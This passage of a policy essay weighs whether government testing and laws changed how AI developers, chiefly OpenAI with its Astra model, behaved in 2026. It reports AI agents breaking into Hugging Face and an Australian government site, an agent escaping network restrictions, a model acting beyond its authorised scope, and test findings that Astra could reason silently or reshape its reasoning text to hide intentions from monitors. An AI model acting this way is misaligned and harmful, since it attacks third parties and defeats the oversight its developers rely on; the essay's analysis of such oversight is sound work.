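AISI also examined whether people could still follow Astra's reasoning. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the text a model writes to itself as it works. AISI estimated that, without writing any such text, Astra could solve half of the maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also shape this text on request in 93 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide its intentions, though AISI hadn't tested whether Astra could evade a monitor. AISI had little time for testing, and some of the maths problems may have been in Astra's training data.

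### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI released Astra with many new safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and added a system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI attributes these measures to the Hugging Face break-in and to its own Preparedness Framework, which sets safety requirements for increasingly capable models, and does not credit AISI with any of them.

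AISI could still have influenced the work, since OpenAI had AISI's results before the release and the new monitor is meant to stop unsanctioned attacks. But OpenAI already used a similar monitor inside the company, so p₀ was probably high. The release also went ahead despite AISI's findings. The state's documented effect was therefore more on how Astra was tested and what customers could learn about it than on the model they received.

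Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and links the decision to the kind of danger AISI had found. That link is the outlet's own interpretation, and other press reports attributed the decision to OpenAI's internal tests. The timing is consistent with AISI having influenced the decision, and holding back a model is a much bigger safety measure than adding a filter. But if OpenAI's own tests had already shown that the model acted outside its authorised scope, the company had enough reason to suspend the launch without AISI.

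In earlier cases, developers gave government testers more credit for changes. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that the US government's testing centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined, the flaws could let an attacker take over the agent's session, and the testers' attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had redesigned its safeguards because government testers had found a way around them.

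These cases clearly meet the conditions on documentation and timing. They also provide fairly good evidence that public testing made a difference, because the developers' own staff had missed the flaws, though private testers might have found them later. Developers also have an interest in praising voluntary cooperation, since doing so could make binding rules look unnecessary. The cases still support the modest conclusion that a public tester gets results when it reports a specific flaw that the developer can fix easily. A tendency to attack outsiders takes much longer to correct, and fixing it may mean delaying a product.

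### Testing in the United States

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on voluntary agreements. But the department can impose export controls, as Anthropic found in June, so developers may take CAISI's requests more seriously than its formal powers would suggest.

CAISI and AISI jointly ran the cyber tests of Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the two agencies published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. The assessment gave defenders an early warning, but neither government could make Moonshot delay the release.

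President Trump tried to make early testing more regular with an executive order on 2 June 2026. The government would get access to the most capable new models up to 30 days before their wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026), and the National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

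Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require developers to obtain a licence. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. In this case, developers may have influenced the order more than it changed their behaviour.

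The order makes it easier for a developer to give officials time to test, but its effect on safety is hard to see so far. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June came before the new scheme was due, so the first obvious candidate for showing an effect was Astra, after the August deadline. OpenAI said in August that it was working with governments and safety organisations to test Astra, according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, but it attributed the delays in the model's development to its own safeguards. Classified benchmarks will make the order's effect harder to judge, because outsiders may never learn which result led to which change.

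### State laws and the White House accord

American states have gone further than the federal government by passing laws that bind developers. The table compares these laws with the two voluntary federal measures.

| Measure | What developers must or may do | Start | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical safety incidents | January 2026 | Yes |
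| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo audits | 2028 for the audits | Yes |
| Executive order | Give the government early access to models | Scheme due August 2026 | No |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls and outside audits | September 2026 | No |

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 has been in force long enough to have had much effect. Every developer above its computing threshold has some duties, and large developers, those with annual revenue above US$500 million, have more, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a large developer up to US$1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute every thirteen minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

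Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the documents are weak evidence of the law's influence. But SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. OpenAI held back work on Astra in August because the model might have reached the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards even for use inside the company. Ignoring that requirement could have broken California law as well as the company's own commitment.

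SB 53 therefore plausibly deserves some credit for OpenAI's caution. That credit is limited, because OpenAI had already adopted the first version of its framework in 2023, and the maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. The law also makes it easier for a developer to weaken its framework openly than to break it quietly, because it allows changes if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons.

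Incident reporting has gaps too. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that SB 53 does not require developers to report near misses. California also can't add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. Much of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophic risk coming true. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it's uncertain whether OpenAI had to report it. A regulator would want to hear about a near miss like the one AISI found in July, where a single careful maintainer stopped the malicious code, before a more capable model makes a similar attempt.

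So far, the New York law can only have affected developers through their preparations for it. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, so officials might learn of a dangerous model while it is still causing harm. The Illinois audits could eventually matter more because someone other than the developer would check its conduct, though an audit in 2028 would be too late to affect 2026 models. The audits would also produce better evidence of whether a law had changed what developers do.

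The White House accord also involves outside audits, but no court can enforce it. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The signing is easy to document, but it doesn't change any model. The accord would begin to pass the test if an auditor found a fault and the developer fixed it, or if a company delayed a release because its new committee objected. The accord can't explain the August safeguards because they came before it.

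### Why developers paused

The largest changes in developers' conduct in 2026 were their own pauses. No government is known to have ordered any of them.

| What stopped | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training at OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks |
| A large training run at OpenAI | The same break-in | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs at OpenAI | The same break-in | Still on hold on 1 September |
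| Work on Astra that lacked new controls | OpenAI's own tests of Astra's cyber skills | As each project met the controls |
| External cyber tests and some riskier training at Anthropic | Break-ins during its own tests | Training paused for several weeks |
| Training and other work with OpenAI's most capable models, in September | An agent in training got past network restrictions | No fixed end date |

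OpenAI used the first two weeks to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its standards for alignment. It kept the large run on hold for longer while it set stricter security requirements for the training environment. These changes are well documented, came soon after the break-in and address the failure that caused it. They are far more likely to have reduced risk than anything in the executive order or the accord.

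OpenAI's September pause began less than a month after the large run restarted and followed another agent's escape from its restrictions. OpenAI said the pause would end when additional safeguards were in place, rather than on a set date, and it is unclear whether the company has lifted every part of it. OpenAI's products kept running during the pause. On 29 September, the company added a section to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that use the model.

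A pause is also easier to announce than to check. OpenAI decided which runs to stop, when its controls were good enough, and when to resume. A government inspector could have checked all three decisions, but no law in force gave an American official that job.

### Did public scrutiny cause the pauses?

Defenders of state action can reply that governments can put pressure on developers without giving them orders, because a company that expects a harsh law has a reason to act before legislators do. By the time OpenAI paused, its agents' break-in was a public scandal, the European Commission was gaining the power to fine developers, and politicians were discussing new laws. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* describes growing pressure on developers to show that they can control their agents.

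The timing of events gives this argument some support. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the matter private. AISI disclosed its own incident in early August, just before OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics site, and that month's pause came at about the same time.

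Existing law may have mattered too. According to Rubin and colleagues, the June executive order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those offences generally require intent, so they apply more readily to a hacker than to a developer whose agent escaped during a test. But developers would still have had reason to worry about lawsuits from the victims, and a company can't easily ask customers to trust agents it has failed to contain.

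Public scrutiny differs from state action, though. Hugging Face is a private company, and much of the pressure came from journalists, customers and outside researchers. Without AISI, OpenAI would still have faced an angry victim, bad publicity and a security hole in its own training systems. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also followed failures at each company much more closely than any law or government finding.

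Governments probably raised the chance of a pause somewhat, and the incidents probably raised it a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had an 80 percent chance of pausing without government pressure and a 90 percent chance with it. Governments would then deserve about 11 percent of the credit. They would deserve most of it only if, without government pressure, OpenAI had been likely to continue training after its agents attacked another company.

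Developers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a short reply to each government finding, stating what they changed, when, and whether they had already planned to. AISI could ask for these replies under its voluntary agreements, without a new law. It could start with a small practical problem it found while testing Astra, where summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80 percent of some long cyber tests. OpenAI could show whether it has fixed the problem, and AISI could check.
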